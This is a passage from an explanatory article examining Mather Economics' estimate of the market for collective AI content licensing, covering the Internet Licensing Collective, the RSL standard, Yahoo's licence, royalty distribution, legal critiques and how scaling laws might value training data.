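# The Mather Economics estimate of the market for collective AI content licensing

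## The November 2026 estimate and who made it

In collective licensing, one organisation grants licences on behalf of many rights holders, collects the fees and shares them out. Songwriters have long sold the right to perform their music this way, and since 2025 a group of web publishers has been trying to do the same with the text that artificial intelligence companies use. On 12 November 2026 Mather Economics, an American firm that analyses data for publishers, estimated what such licences could bring in. Guaglione (2026) reported in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that, by this estimate, publishers could receive the equivalent of 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, and within three years the market could be larger than U.S. display advertising (banners and similar advertisements on web pages and in apps).

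The estimate came out on the day that the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit until then called the RSL Collective, announced Yahoo as its first paying licensee. There were no settled prices to compare it with. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026), from Digital Content Next, a trade association of online publishers, describes a market without consensus on valuation, attribution, access or compensation, and warns that early pricing precedents may prove hard to change. A rough estimate can matter in such a market because negotiators may start from it.

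### How AI companies use publishers' work

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts out as a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the developer runs text through the model in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. According to an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the datasets behind the leading models contain trillions of tokens that developers collected from the public web. After training, the model does not retrieve the articles it was trained on. Their influence is mixed into the parameters with that of all the other text, and it is hard to trace a given answer back to a given newspaper.

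Retrieval, also called grounding, happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches for relevant pages, fetches them and adds passages from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This lets the model answer questions about events after its training ended. The operator can also log which pages the system fetched and which it cited.

The two uses call for different kinds of payment. A developer trains on an article once for each model, perhaps years after publication, whereas an answer service may fetch the same article thousands of times in a day and then never again. In Digiday's *WTF is pay per 'demonstrated' value in AI content licensing?*, an unnamed publishing executive described an annual feature that AI agents try to scrape as soon as it appears. The publisher could get a good price for it in the first 24 hours but probably not afterwards.

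Licensing has been moving towards retrieval. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 agreements, finds that training is becoming less common in them. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, also sees AI companies starting to pay when a publisher's content appears in an answer, although nobody has settled how to measure its value. He thinks large deals like those OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and others signed over the past few years are slowing down.

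Publishers want payment because chatbots can summarise their articles without sending readers to their sites. Search engines and social networks also used publishers' information, but they sent back some of their users, and publishers earned money from those visits through advertising and subscriptions. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* links the change to falling traffic, advertising revenue and subscriber conversion. It adds that Google reportedly crawls far more pages than before for each visitor it sends back, and that other AI services have even worse ratios. A publisher that tries to opt out of Google's AI crawling also harms its visibility in search.

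Publishers can block other companies' crawlers, but Digiday reports that this is not very effective, so they have little leverage when they ask for money. Small publishers are even worse off. Digital Content Next notes that they often lack the resources to negotiate directly and that licensing revenue has gone mostly to a fairly small group. A collective is meant to spread the cost of negotiating over thousands of members and give AI companies a reason to deal with publishers they would otherwise ignore.

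### The two claims

In Guaglione's wording, collective licensing "could generate publisher compensation equal to 15% to 35% of AI company revenue". The second claim is that the market "could surpass" U.S. display advertising in three years, around the end of 2029. Neither claim comes with a probability.

Five days later, the Japanese trade site Media Innovation covered the estimate in 久遠 (2026), *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*, which gave the same range and three years but described the 15% to 35% as the size of the collective licensing market. Compensation is what publishers receive, while the market may also include what the collective keeps for its own costs, which the ILC intends to hold to 10% or less. If licensees paid 15% to 35% of revenue and the collective kept 10% of that, publishers would receive 13.5% to 31.5%.

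A larger ambiguity is whether the range is a forecast of payments, as both accounts suggest, or a measure of how much of AI companies' revenue depends on content, on the assumption that publishers would be paid all of it. The difference is large in practice, because buyers seldom pay a supplier the full value of what they buy. Guaglione's description of the method gives some reason to suspect the second meaning. Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and applied its own economic model, which incorporates training-data scaling laws. These are fitted formulas that predict an AI model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on. They can help estimate what data contributes to a model, but they do not account for bargaining or for what a court would order a company to pay.

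Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez propose a method with similar components in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*. They argue that scaling laws and economic theory together reveal what share of a model's total value comes from its training data, and that the proportions in which a developer mixes its sources indicate how to divide that share among those sources. Neither press account of the Mather estimate mentions their work, and the resemblance does not show that Mather used it.

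Only press accounts of the Mather report are available, and they omit its title, named authors, equations and caveats, as well as the revenue figures Mather used and the growth rate behind the three-year projection. "Current annual revenue" could mean what a company earned over the past twelve months or its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company whose monthly sales double steadily over a year, the second figure is about a third higher than the first.

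The growth rate matters more. For licensing to match display advertising at a 35% share, AI companies' revenue would have to be nearly three times the size of the display market. At a 15% share, it would have to be nearly seven times the size. If revenue had to double every year for three years to reach the target at 35%, it would have to grow about 2.65-fold every year at 15%. The projection could therefore hold at one end of Mather's range and fail badly at the other, and Guaglione does not report which end it assumes.

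The estimate could also be off because it uses revenue from only OpenAI and Anthropic. The ILC's first licensee is a different company, Yahoo, which took the license for an answer service called Scout. If Google, Microsoft and Meta also paid, the market would be larger than the calculation implies. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from coding tools as well as from answering questions about the news, and publishers have a much less obvious claim to the coding revenue.

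### Mather Economics and its tie to the collective

Mather helps publishers earn more from their readers. Its founder and chief executive, Matt Lindsay, describes some of this work in *New business models shaped 2025* (Lindsay, 2025), a review of the year for the news media association INMA. Mather's staff group a publication's readers by what they are likely to pay and set different offers and prices for each group. Software called Sophi decides when to show a paywall by weighing the chance that a reader will subscribe against the advertising revenue the publisher would lose by turning the reader away. The review's case studies cover the *Tampa Bay Times*, the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, the *Bangor Daily News* and the Finnish group Alma Media.

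This expertise is relevant, since the firm's business is working out what people will pay for journalism. But there is much less evidence about AI licences. A publisher can test a subscription price on thousands of readers and get results in weeks. Perhaps a few dozen AI companies buy content, and many of the prices are secret. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the ILC, would not tell Guaglione what Yahoo is paying.

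Lindsay favoured this kind of licensing before the estimate appeared. In the same review, he predicted that frameworks such as Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an open standard for stating a website's licensing terms in a form crawlers can read, would let publishers earn money from AI products in 2026. He argued that defined rights and prices and low transaction costs would let the market work smoothly, and cited digital music as the precedent.

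The RSL Collective later hired Lindsay to develop a pricing structure for content that AI companies license. Digiday reported this before the collective changed its name, and said the work was still in progress. Lindsay, who founded the firm that estimated the market, was thus also helping the main prospective seller in that market to set its prices.

No source establishes that the collective commissioned or paid for the estimate. Guaglione calls the document a report from Mather Economics and names no client. 久遠 calls it Mather's 独自分析 ("own analysis" or "original analysis"), which leaves open who paid for it. *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes passages from the ILC's launch announcement, none of which mention Mather. The shared release date may reflect coordination, but it is weak evidence about funding.

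Mather's clients are publishers, and its founder has worked for an organisation that would benefit if AI companies came to regard 15% as a modest request. The estimate therefore needs support from outside the firm, especially while public accounts of it omit its equations and assumptions. It could still be right, and industries often get their first market forecasts from people with a stake in them.

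### The premises

Any estimate of this kind multiplies several quantities together, whether or not its makers set them out separately. The breakdown below is a way to examine the result and should not be mistaken for Mather's model:

share of AI revenue paid to publishers = C × R × B × L

C is the share of AI companies' revenue that depends on content. R is the share of C that comes from content the collective represents, B is the share of that value which publishers obtain in fees, and L is the share of AI revenue that belongs to companies with a licence. If C were 60%, the product of R, B and L would have to be 25% to give a result of 15%, and about 58% to give 35%. Even if R, B and L were each 80%, which would be a remarkable success for a new organisation, their product would be 51%, less than the 58% needed for a result of 35%.

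The estimate therefore needs the following to be true:

- **Content accounts for a large and measurable part of what AI products earn.** Chips, engineering and research also contribute, and scaling laws have to be able to separate the contribution of data from theirs.
- **A value that comes from training data also applies to retrieval.** Yahoo's licence is for an answer service, and publishers are increasingly selling access for answers. Mather's model may have a part that deals with retrieval, but the press accounts mention only training data.
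- **The collective represents enough of the content that matters.** Its more than 3,000 media brands and other members supply only part of what models learn from, which also includes computer code, forum posts and books.
- **Publishers can turn most of that value into a price.** An AI company loses little when one publisher withdraws and all the others stay, so the price depends on members holding together. The ILC lets them keep their separate deals and choose which licences to accept. The fee would also come out of revenue, before the AI company has paid for its computing.
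- **AI companies have to pay.** Either courts must find that their copying falls outside fair use, the U.S. doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment, or publishers must be able to keep crawlers away from their pages.
- **The percentage applies across the industry.** Companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic would have to accept similar terms, and the fee would have to cover revenue from products that make little use of publishers' work.
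- **AI revenue grows fast enough by late 2029.** The percentage has to hold up as that revenue grows, and the total has to overtake a display advertising market that may itself be growing.

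## How a collective licence for AI content works

A blanket licence is a collective licence that covers everything in the collective's catalogue for a single fee. *AI Licensing 101* (2025), a glossary from the News/Media Alliance, an American trade group for news publishers, calls a collective licence voluntary when the collective negotiates the rates itself. Rights holders sometimes decide whether to take part only after the negotiation ends.

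Publishers have other ways to sell to AI companies. In a bilateral deal, one publisher negotiates with one company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* that these deals are worth up to $50 million a year and go mostly to the largest groups. In a content marketplace, an operator offers many publishers' work and each buyer picks what it wants, so the publishers still compete on price.

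A publisher can also charge each time an AI company's crawler fetches a page. This is easy to automate because a web server can respond with a standard "payment required" code. But the publisher earns the same amount whether the company then uses the page in a thousand answers or in none. The request may also go unpaid. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, says its customers handle over a billion of these payment requests a day, but that figure doesn't show how many crawlers pay.

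Under a statutory licence, the government sets the price and conditions, and a company that meets them may use the work without asking the owner. News/Media Alliance calls these licences "generally disfavored". Some countries also have extended collective licences, under which a collective's terms apply to owners who never joined it, though those owners can usually opt out.

Collectives arose because it is hard to control who uses a published work. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, point out that a creator cannot in practice stop others from using a work once it is published, and that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Most rights holders want people to use their work and would like to be paid for it, but pursuing each user separately can cost more than the fee.

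### From a website's terms to a licence

The ILC's system starts with robots.txt, a text file that website owners have long used to list the pages that crawlers may visit. With RSL, an owner adds a line to that file pointing to a second file, which holds the licensing terms. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) introduced the standard and the collective together in September 2025, with Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc. and Medium among the first supporters.

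The terms distinguish uses that a publisher may want to price differently. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025) defines "ai-train" for training, "ai-input" for retrieval and AI search summaries, and "ai-index" for storing pages in an AI system's own index. Ordinary search, meaning links and short excerpts, has a separate label, so a newspaper can agree to appear in search results but not in the AI summary above them. If its terms both permit and prohibit the same use, the prohibition takes precedence.

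The publisher then states what it wants in return. It can ask for a one-off payment, a subscription, or a fee each time a company crawls its pages, trains on them or uses them to produce an answer. It can ask for a credit and a link instead of money. Noncommercial projects can request a contribution towards their upkeep, an option the committee developed with Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free licences.

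Members join a collective licence by naming it in their files. A company that accepts the licence gains access to every site that names it, so one agreement can cover thousands of publishers. 久遠 reports that the ILC's blanket licence is designed to open up billions of web pages in this way.

The organisation offered two versions of its training licence under its old name, and RSL Collective's *Collective License* supplies the code for both. Under the attribution version, a site lets companies train on its content in return for links. Under the royalty version, the site instead earns money whenever an AI application uses that content to generate a result. The royalty therefore depends on how the model is used after training, and someone has to work out which sites contributed to each answer.

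Publishers have endorsed RSL much faster than they have installed it. More than 1,500 organisations supported the standard by December 2025, according to the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard with New Capabilities* (2025). But IPTC's *RSL — License*, a survey by the body that sets technical standards for news media, finds the licence line in the robots.txt files of only 2 of 502 publishers, Bild and the Guardian. The true figure may be higher, since publishers can also attach their terms through a web page's code or through their server.

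The specification lists many things that crawlers "must" do, but it cannot force a company to comply. AI companies had yet to comply with the standard when Doug Leeds, the ILC's co-founder, discussed it with Digiday. Leeds was not worried, and thought RSL could still reduce the cost and friction of licensing. He said an AI company could not possibly find every site's lawyers and negotiate with them by telephone.

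### Members, Yahoo and the fee

Membership is free and commits a publisher to very little. Veseling (2026), in *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*, reports on a webinar in which John Boyden, the collective's head of partnerships, said a publisher could join one month and leave the next. Boyden encouraged members to negotiate directly with AI companies if they thought they could get more that way. He said the collective appealed to AI companies because they could make one deal instead of 100,000.

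These loose terms make it easy to recruit publishers, but they make the catalogue less dependable. A newspaper with unusually valuable archives may prefer its own deal, and any member can decline a particular licence. A licence could therefore cover at most the ILC's more than 3,000 members, and Yahoo's licence may cover fewer.

Yahoo is also an unusual first customer. It backed RSL from the start, one of its employees sits on the committee that runs the standard, and Veseling lists it among the companies the collective represents. So the first buyer had helped write the seller's technical rules and, as a large publisher, might receive some of the money back. Its licence shows that the system has produced a commercial contract, but it is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would agree to, since neither appears among the collective's backers.

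Yahoo pays a blanket fee to use members' content in Scout. The fee depends on what Leeds, in Guaglione's report, called "demand-side revenue". In advertising, the demand side means the advertisers, so the phrase may refer to the money Scout earns from them, but it could also include subscriptions or other sales. Mather based its estimate on a percentage of everything a company earns, which would be a much larger commitment than the same percentage of one product's revenue.

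Leeds also said, "As the revenue scales, the percentage scales." This could mean that the rate rises as a licensee grows, or only that a fixed rate yields more money from a larger one. At a fixed 5%, a service earning $10 million would pay $500,000 and one earning $100 million would pay $5 million. The larger service would pay $10 million if its rate rose to 10%. Either way, a new company would pay little at first. Leeds presented this as an advantage because it lets new products enter the market.

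The plan to charge a share of revenue is older than the Mather estimate. In April 2026, Boyden said the collective believed it could take a percentage of what AI companies earn from their products, and called this "a $100 billion opportunity for publishers". Veseling reports no calculation behind that number.

### Dividing the money

After the licensee pays, the collective divides the money among publishers. Leeds told Guaglione that the ILC had worked out the rules for this with its publishers. Guaglione writes that a publisher's share depends on how much of its content the AI product uses, whether the product uses it for grounding or displays it in the answer, and whether the product credits the publisher. For example, content that the product uses to check a fact might earn less than detailed election results displayed with a credit to the Associated Press.

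The figures in this example, including the point values, are invented. An answer service earns $20 million and pays a fee of 5%, or $1 million. The collective keeps 10% for its costs and has $900,000 to share among three publishers. It gives a publisher 1 point each time the service consults a page to check a fact, 4 when the service uses the publisher's content in an answer without credit, and 10 when it displays the content with credit.

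| Invented publisher | Fact checks | Uncredited uses | Credited uses | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 10 million | 5 million | 4 million | 70 million | $630,000 |
| Recipe site | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million | 20 million | $180,000 |
| Local newspaper | 6 million | 1 million | 0 | 10 million | $90,000 |

The service used content from the local newspaper 7 million times and from the recipe site 5 million times, but the recipe site earns twice as much. If every use counted equally, the local newspaper would get about $203,000. The weights can therefore matter as much to a small publisher as the size of the fee.

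Because the total fee depends only on revenue, the licensee has no reason to use less content. If Yahoo doubled the number of pages that Scout consulted and its revenue stayed the same, publishers would receive no more money and the value of each point would halve. Each point would also lose half its value if a fourth publisher joined with 100 million points and the fee did not rise. With a charge per crawl, heavier use brings publishers more money, but the AI company has a reason to fetch less.

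Under a blanket fee, crediting a source affects only how the money is divided among publishers, so an AI company saves nothing by leaving the credit out. If it had to pay extra each time it named a source, it might stop naming sources.

### Spotify, ASCAP and the photocopier

Leeds compared the ILC to Spotify, which sets aside part of its revenue for rights holders and divides most of it according to how often people play their recordings. He also noted a limit to the comparison, saying that with Spotify "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different." Spotify can count plays because one is much like another, but an AI product may take a single number from one article and four paragraphs from the next, so the ILC needed rules for converting these uses into a common unit.

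Spotify's listeners also choose most of what they hear, whereas an answer service chooses its own sources, usually without the user noticing. Under the ILC's rules, these choices determine which publishers earn money, so the company that pays the fee can influence which publishers receive it. This would matter most for a licensee that publishes articles itself, as Yahoo does.

The ILC is organised more like ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers. According to CCC's *Creating Solutions* (2021), ASCAP offered the first major collective licence in the United States, to bars, radio stations and other places that needed to perform a wide range of music. The RSL Collective's founders named ASCAP and its rival BMI as their models. RSL Collective's *Collective Representation for the Internet* says the music groups pooled rights into "a single, indispensable offering" and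 promises members similar services, including negotiation, billing and audits of licensees.

It is difficult for a collective to be indispensable to AI companies. ASCAP's members can also license their songs directly, so loose membership does not in itself make a collective weak. But a radio station that plays music all day would find it very hard to avoid ASCAP's songs and knows that it needs permission to broadcast them, whereas an AI company can still argue that it needs no permission.

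Collective licences for text came into use after the photocopier. A company whose staff copied articles could not write to every publisher, so it bought one licence from the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) in the United States or from a similar body elsewhere. In July 2024, CCC added the internal use of copyrighted material in AI systems to the annual licences it sells to companies, Publishers Weekly reported. Publishers opt in, and CCC divides the money based on usage data, according to Digiday. CCC's customers are mostly businesses that want to use articles in their private systems, whereas the ILC is licensing a product that answers questions from the public.

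Text licensing has brought in modest sums. Publishers' Licensing Services, which distributes such fees to publishers in Britain, pays out over £50 million (about $66.5 million) a year. Boyden's $100 billion is roughly 1,500 times as much. The comparison is rough, since the first figure covers a single country and the second a hoped-for market of AI companies. But CCC described collective licences as a way to handle "less significant" uses of copyright and low-value transactions. If Mather is right, publishers would collect a large part of an industry's revenue through a type of licence that developed around office photocopying.

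Older text collectives also spend more on administration than the ILC plans to. In Canada, Access Copyright keeps 30% of its licensing royalties for administration, according to its *More on Royalty Distributions*. The ILC's 10% ceiling may be realistic if software does most of this work, but the ILC has only just announced its first licensee and has not yet shown that it can collect, check and pay at that cost.

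### Can anyone tell whose work a model used?

In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), the legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that collective licensing cannot work for training. ASCAP can pay songwriters because it has data on which songs people play. Language models provide no comparable data, since nobody can reliably tell which books or articles shaped a given answer, or by how much. A collective for training data therefore could not base payments on use.

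Sag argues in a ProMarket essay that the collective would have no better option than to divide its money equally among everyone with a claim, including people who once wrote a social media post. Most shares would be smaller than the cost of sending them. Even ASCAP sends no cheque for less than $100 and makes no direct deposit of less than $1. Sag expects the money to go to the large owners who already have deals, and the organisation to operate "more like a tax" than like any existing American collective.

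This last point matters less if the pool is larger. If 100 million people had a claim to $1 billion, each would get $10 before costs, and finding and verifying them could easily use up the money. If the pool were the $100 billion that Boyden hopes for, each would get $1,000, which is well worth paying out, so small owners could receive something. Their payments would still not depend on how much their work had contributed, so the comparison with a tax would hold.

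Text collectives already make some payments of this kind. CCC's *Non–Title-Specific Royalties for Publishers, Transcript* (2021) describes how CCC passes on royalties from abroad that no one has assigned to a title. Access Copyright takes royalties it cannot attach to specific works, adds 15% of all its distributable revenue, and pays the total to writers and visual artists who have signed up. It divides 40% of that pool equally among eligible recipients. So a collective can operate without tracing every use if its members accept a rough formula. This answers Sag's practical worry better than his worry about fairness. Also, Access Copyright pays people who have registered with it, whereas the text in a large model comes from vast numbers of people who will never register with any collective.

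Sag's second objection is that the owners who are easy to deal with do not have enough text. He and Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. A collective could offer more text than one newspaper. If each page held 1,000 tokens, an assumption made here only for scale, 5 billion pages would contain 5 trillion tokens, a third of the Llama 3 total. However, some of those pages would come from sites that do not own the copyright in them. Reddit supports RSL, but its users own the copyright in their posts, and Sag notes that Reddit could not sue an AI company for infringing it.

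With retrieval, by contrast, the operator of an answer service can log the pages it uses. Publishers are trying to standardise these records. SPUR, a group founded by the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and other British media companies, is building technical standards and a licensing framework, though the Reuters Institute notes that it is not a collective. By October 2026 SPUR had published version 1.0 of its standard for tracking how AI companies use content, according to *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (Rijo, 2026). Later that month, publisher groups gave the standard further backing in an appeal to European and Canadian leaders, as *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (Rijo, 2026) reports.

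Under RSL, a publisher can make a licence conditional on reports that record each instance of access, grounding and citation. A company that cannot supply these reports must treat its use of the content as unlicensed. The RSL specification gives a SPUR report as an example.

The AI company produces these records, so the collective needs a right to audit them. They show which passages the service gave to the model, but not how much each passage changed the answer. If ten newspapers run the same agency story and the service fetches one copy, the log identifies that newspaper but not necessarily the agency that did the reporting. Still, the records provide far more evidence of use than anyone has for training, and they are probably enough to divide a fee in a way that most members would tolerate.

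Sag accepts much of this. He thinks there is a case for licensing retrieval, because answers that draw on fetched pages often quote or closely paraphrase them. His objection therefore matters little for the Yahoo licence, which covers an answer service. It is more serious for the collective's training licence. RSL Collective's *Fair Compensation for Publishers and Creators* promises a royalty each time a member's work generates an AI output, including when the model produces the output without retrieval. Nobody can yet count how often a work used in training does this. Weyl and Castro Fernandez try to avoid the problem by valuing whole categories of data instead of individual works.

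### The case for standard terms

Sag cites the difficulty of licensing as a reason to doubt that it can replace fair use. Christian Peukert, writing in the same ProMarket series, argues that the individual deals companies are already signing are worse than a collective system. He worries about competition among AI companies, because negotiating and auditing large content deals takes specialised staff and a lot of capital, which OpenAI and Google have but new companies lack. Some deals are exclusive, and others have the same effect by giving the first buyer better terms or earlier access. Only the largest publishers can negotiate for themselves, so Peukert expects both industries to become more concentrated.

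He also argues that AI companies need continuing access to new material because data lose value as the world changes. In a field experiment with a news site, he and his colleagues found that personalised recommendations lost all their advantage in clicks after a day and a half without fresh data on what the user had read. This finding concerns data on readers' habits, so it applies only loosely to articles. An old article on the causes of the First World War may remain useful to a model for decades, but an answer service that covers the news clearly needs current articles.

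Peukert proposes a blanket licence open to every qualified developer on the same published terms. A public authority or a collecting body would run it, and a rate-setting board would periodically adjust the fee based on evidence of how much different kinds of data improve models. Larger AI companies would pay more, and existing collectives would distribute the money to both large and small owners. He says CCC, Australia's Copyright Agency and Germany's VG WORT have begun to license AI use, and discloses that VG WORT represents his rights as an author.

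The ILC offers some of what Peukert proposes. Smaller publishers can join on the same terms as large ones, and a new AI company can begin with a small fee. But the most important parts of Peukert's scheme depend on law. A voluntary collective has no duty to treat all AI companies alike, and its members can turn down a licence or sell exclusive rights elsewhere. The News/Media Alliance's dislike of statutory licences suggests that many publishers would resist a statutory scheme, which would guarantee them payment but remove their right to refuse.

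### Whether the money reaches authors

Peukert assumes that the collectives would pass payments on to creators. In the European Union this may often not happen, according to a paper that Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam posted on 16 October 2026. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes the paper in detail. EU rules direct licensing money to the copyright holder, which is often a publisher, record label or film studio that acquired the rights from the author. Stronger copyright can therefore bring in more money without any of it reaching the author.

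Izyumenko challenges the claim that AI companies must pay because creators have a human right to payment. In March 2026, the European Parliament similarly called widespread copying by AI providers a violation of creators' fundamental rights. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights does recognise everyone's right to benefit from the material interests in works "of which [she or] he is the author". But a company that has bought the copyright is not the author, and Izyumenko argues that it cannot simply rely on the author's right. She agrees that creators should share in the value of AI systems, and asks what a payment scheme would have to do to ensure that they do.

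The same problem arises in the United States. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) finds that two bills, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, are addressed to copyright owners, although many working authors have transferred their rights. Authors who have done so get a share of a new licence only if a contract or statute provides one. Staff journalists are in much the same position, because a US employer normally owns what its employees write for it.

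Legislators could give authors a right to payment that they keep after transferring their copyright, or charge AI companies a levy. Martin Senftleben, in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, prefers a levy on what AI systems produce. Collectives would have to manage the levy and could put the money into social and cultural funds for authors. Izyumenko finds weaknesses in both approaches. Private collectives can also set how publishers and creators split royalties, as Access Copyright does in its guidelines, so that an author's share does not depend entirely on the publisher's goodwill.

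Mather estimates "publisher compensation", so its range of 15% to 35% could be right even if authors received none of the money. The objection applies to a separate claim, that these payments would sustain the reporting and writing on which AI products depend. A licence that pays only the copyright owner lets the publisher decide how to use the money, and it might pay journalists, repay debt or replace lost advertising revenue.

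## How much of an AI model's value comes from its data

A collective can divide a fee without knowing how much its members' work is worth to the company that pays. Mather had to estimate that value because it calculated a sum for publishers from AI companies' revenue. Guaglione says Mather's model incorporates scaling laws. Deriving a share of revenue from a scaling law requires estimating how much worse a model would be with less data and how much revenue its developer would then lose, then deciding how much of that loss to credit to the data. Researchers have studied the first question for years. There is far less evidence on the second, and the third is partly a matter of convention.

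### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A/N^a is the error due to the model's limited size, which shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^b is the error due to its limited data, which shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can always guess the next word. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its conclusions.

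Each time the model predicts a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. The error, L, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At an error of 1.97, the correct token typically received a probability of about 14%.

The original constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that these constants fitted it poorly. Their *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two sets of constants give these results:

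| | Original constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Error from limited model size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Error from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total error, including E | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Error added by removing 1% of the data | 0.00046 | 0.00028 |
| Error added by removing half the data | 0.035 | 0.022 |

The refit barely changes the total but more than halves the part due to limited data. An estimate of what data is worth could therefore depend heavily on the choice of constants.

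One percent of Chinchilla's training data is 14 billion tokens, which the *New York Times* would need about 300 years to write at the rate Sag and Yu assumed. A model trained without that 1% would be almost exactly as good. With the refitted constants, removing half the data adds 78 times as much error as removing 1%, although it removes only 50 times as much text. If fifty publishers each held 1% of the data, and each were paid the value the model would lose if that publisher alone withdrew, their payments would total less than two thirds of the value lost if all fifty withdrew.

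Each extra token of training data helps a model less than the one before. Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026), in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, prove that this holds under all the common scaling laws. They also point out that the Chinchilla law measures data only by quantity, so a token from a court report counts the same as one from a spam page.

Removing even half the data has a seemingly small effect, lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 13.6%. A developer could also make up for the missing text by building a larger model. Under the refitted formula, a model trained on half the data would need about 170 billion parameters to match Chinchilla. Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so the training run would cost about 22% more, and the larger model would also cost more to run. With the original constants, the model would need nearly five times as many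 parameters as Chinchilla and about two and a half times the computation. But the refitted formula implies that once about 87% of the data is gone, no model, however large, could match Chinchilla.

### From error to revenue

The DeepMind team wanted the lowest error for a given amount of computation. Suppose a developer makes its model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less text, which leaves the training cost about the same. If the error falls, the developer should keep going in that direction until the gain from a larger model just offsets the loss from less data. At that point:

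a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Each side is how much a small proportional change in one input affects error, so when the two sides are equal, 1% more parameters helps as much as 1% more data. For Chinchilla, the refitted constants give nearly equal sides, 0.0283 and 0.0275. The original constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that Chinchilla had too little data for its size. The refit therefore agrees better with the rule of thumb that Chinchilla made famous, 20 training tokens for each parameter.

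The balance between data and parameters results from the developer's choice of N and D, which is calculated as if data were free. A developer that paid for text by the token would buy less of it and build a larger model. If it spent as much on data as on computation, it would choose N and D so that 1% more data helped twice as much as 1% more parameters. The balance therefore depends on what the inputs cost the developer and not on what customers are willing to pay, so it doesn't show that data deserves half the revenue.

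Developers also now train past the balance point. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. At that ratio, the refitted formula implies that 1% more data helps only about 40% as much as 1% more parameters.

Economists often value an input by its marginal product, meaning what a little more of it adds. By that rule, a 15% share for data means that losing 1% of the data would cut revenue by 0.15%. In the Chinchilla example, losing 1% adds 0.00028 to the error, so revenue would have to fall by about 0.5% for every 0.001 of added error. For a 35% share, it would have to fall by about 1.3%. With as much data as Llama 3 used, revenue would have to be more than twice as sensitive to error. Revenue could be that sensitive, since customers can switch to a rival whose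 model is only slightly better. But scaling laws don't account for customers or prices, so estimating the sensitivity requires other evidence.

The share of a model's value that comes from its data would be hard to measure. Models with similar average prediction error can differ greatly in what they can do, because most tokens are easy to predict and the useful ones may be rare. Dai and Zheng (2026) note in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* that it isn't obvious how error on a type of text relates to performance on a task. Revenue also depends on the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and on price, advertising and the software that people already use.

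The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, gives a different answer. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a model needs both data and computation and is worthless if either is missing. Whichever joins last adds all the value, so each receives half. If engineering counts as a third indispensable input, data's share falls to a third. If electricity also counts separately from chips, data's share falls to a quarter. The last two results lie within Mather's range, although only the list of contributors has changed, not the model or its customers.

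*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists data, computing power and algorithms as the inputs to AI production and calls data the least understood. It describes estimating data's contribution to production as one of the field's open problems. A scaling law can show that a model would be much worse without data, but it would also be much worse without computing power, and revenue has to pay for both.

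### Weyl and Castro Fernandez's proposal

Weyl, an economist, and Castro Fernandez, a computer scientist, want to make payment practical without fully solving this problem. AI companies have argued that they cannot compensate millions of creators because working out what each piece of data is worth would use up most of its value. Weyl and Castro Fernandez accept that the valuation methods researchers have proposed so far are impractical, but argue that AI companies already produce the necessary information each time they train a model.

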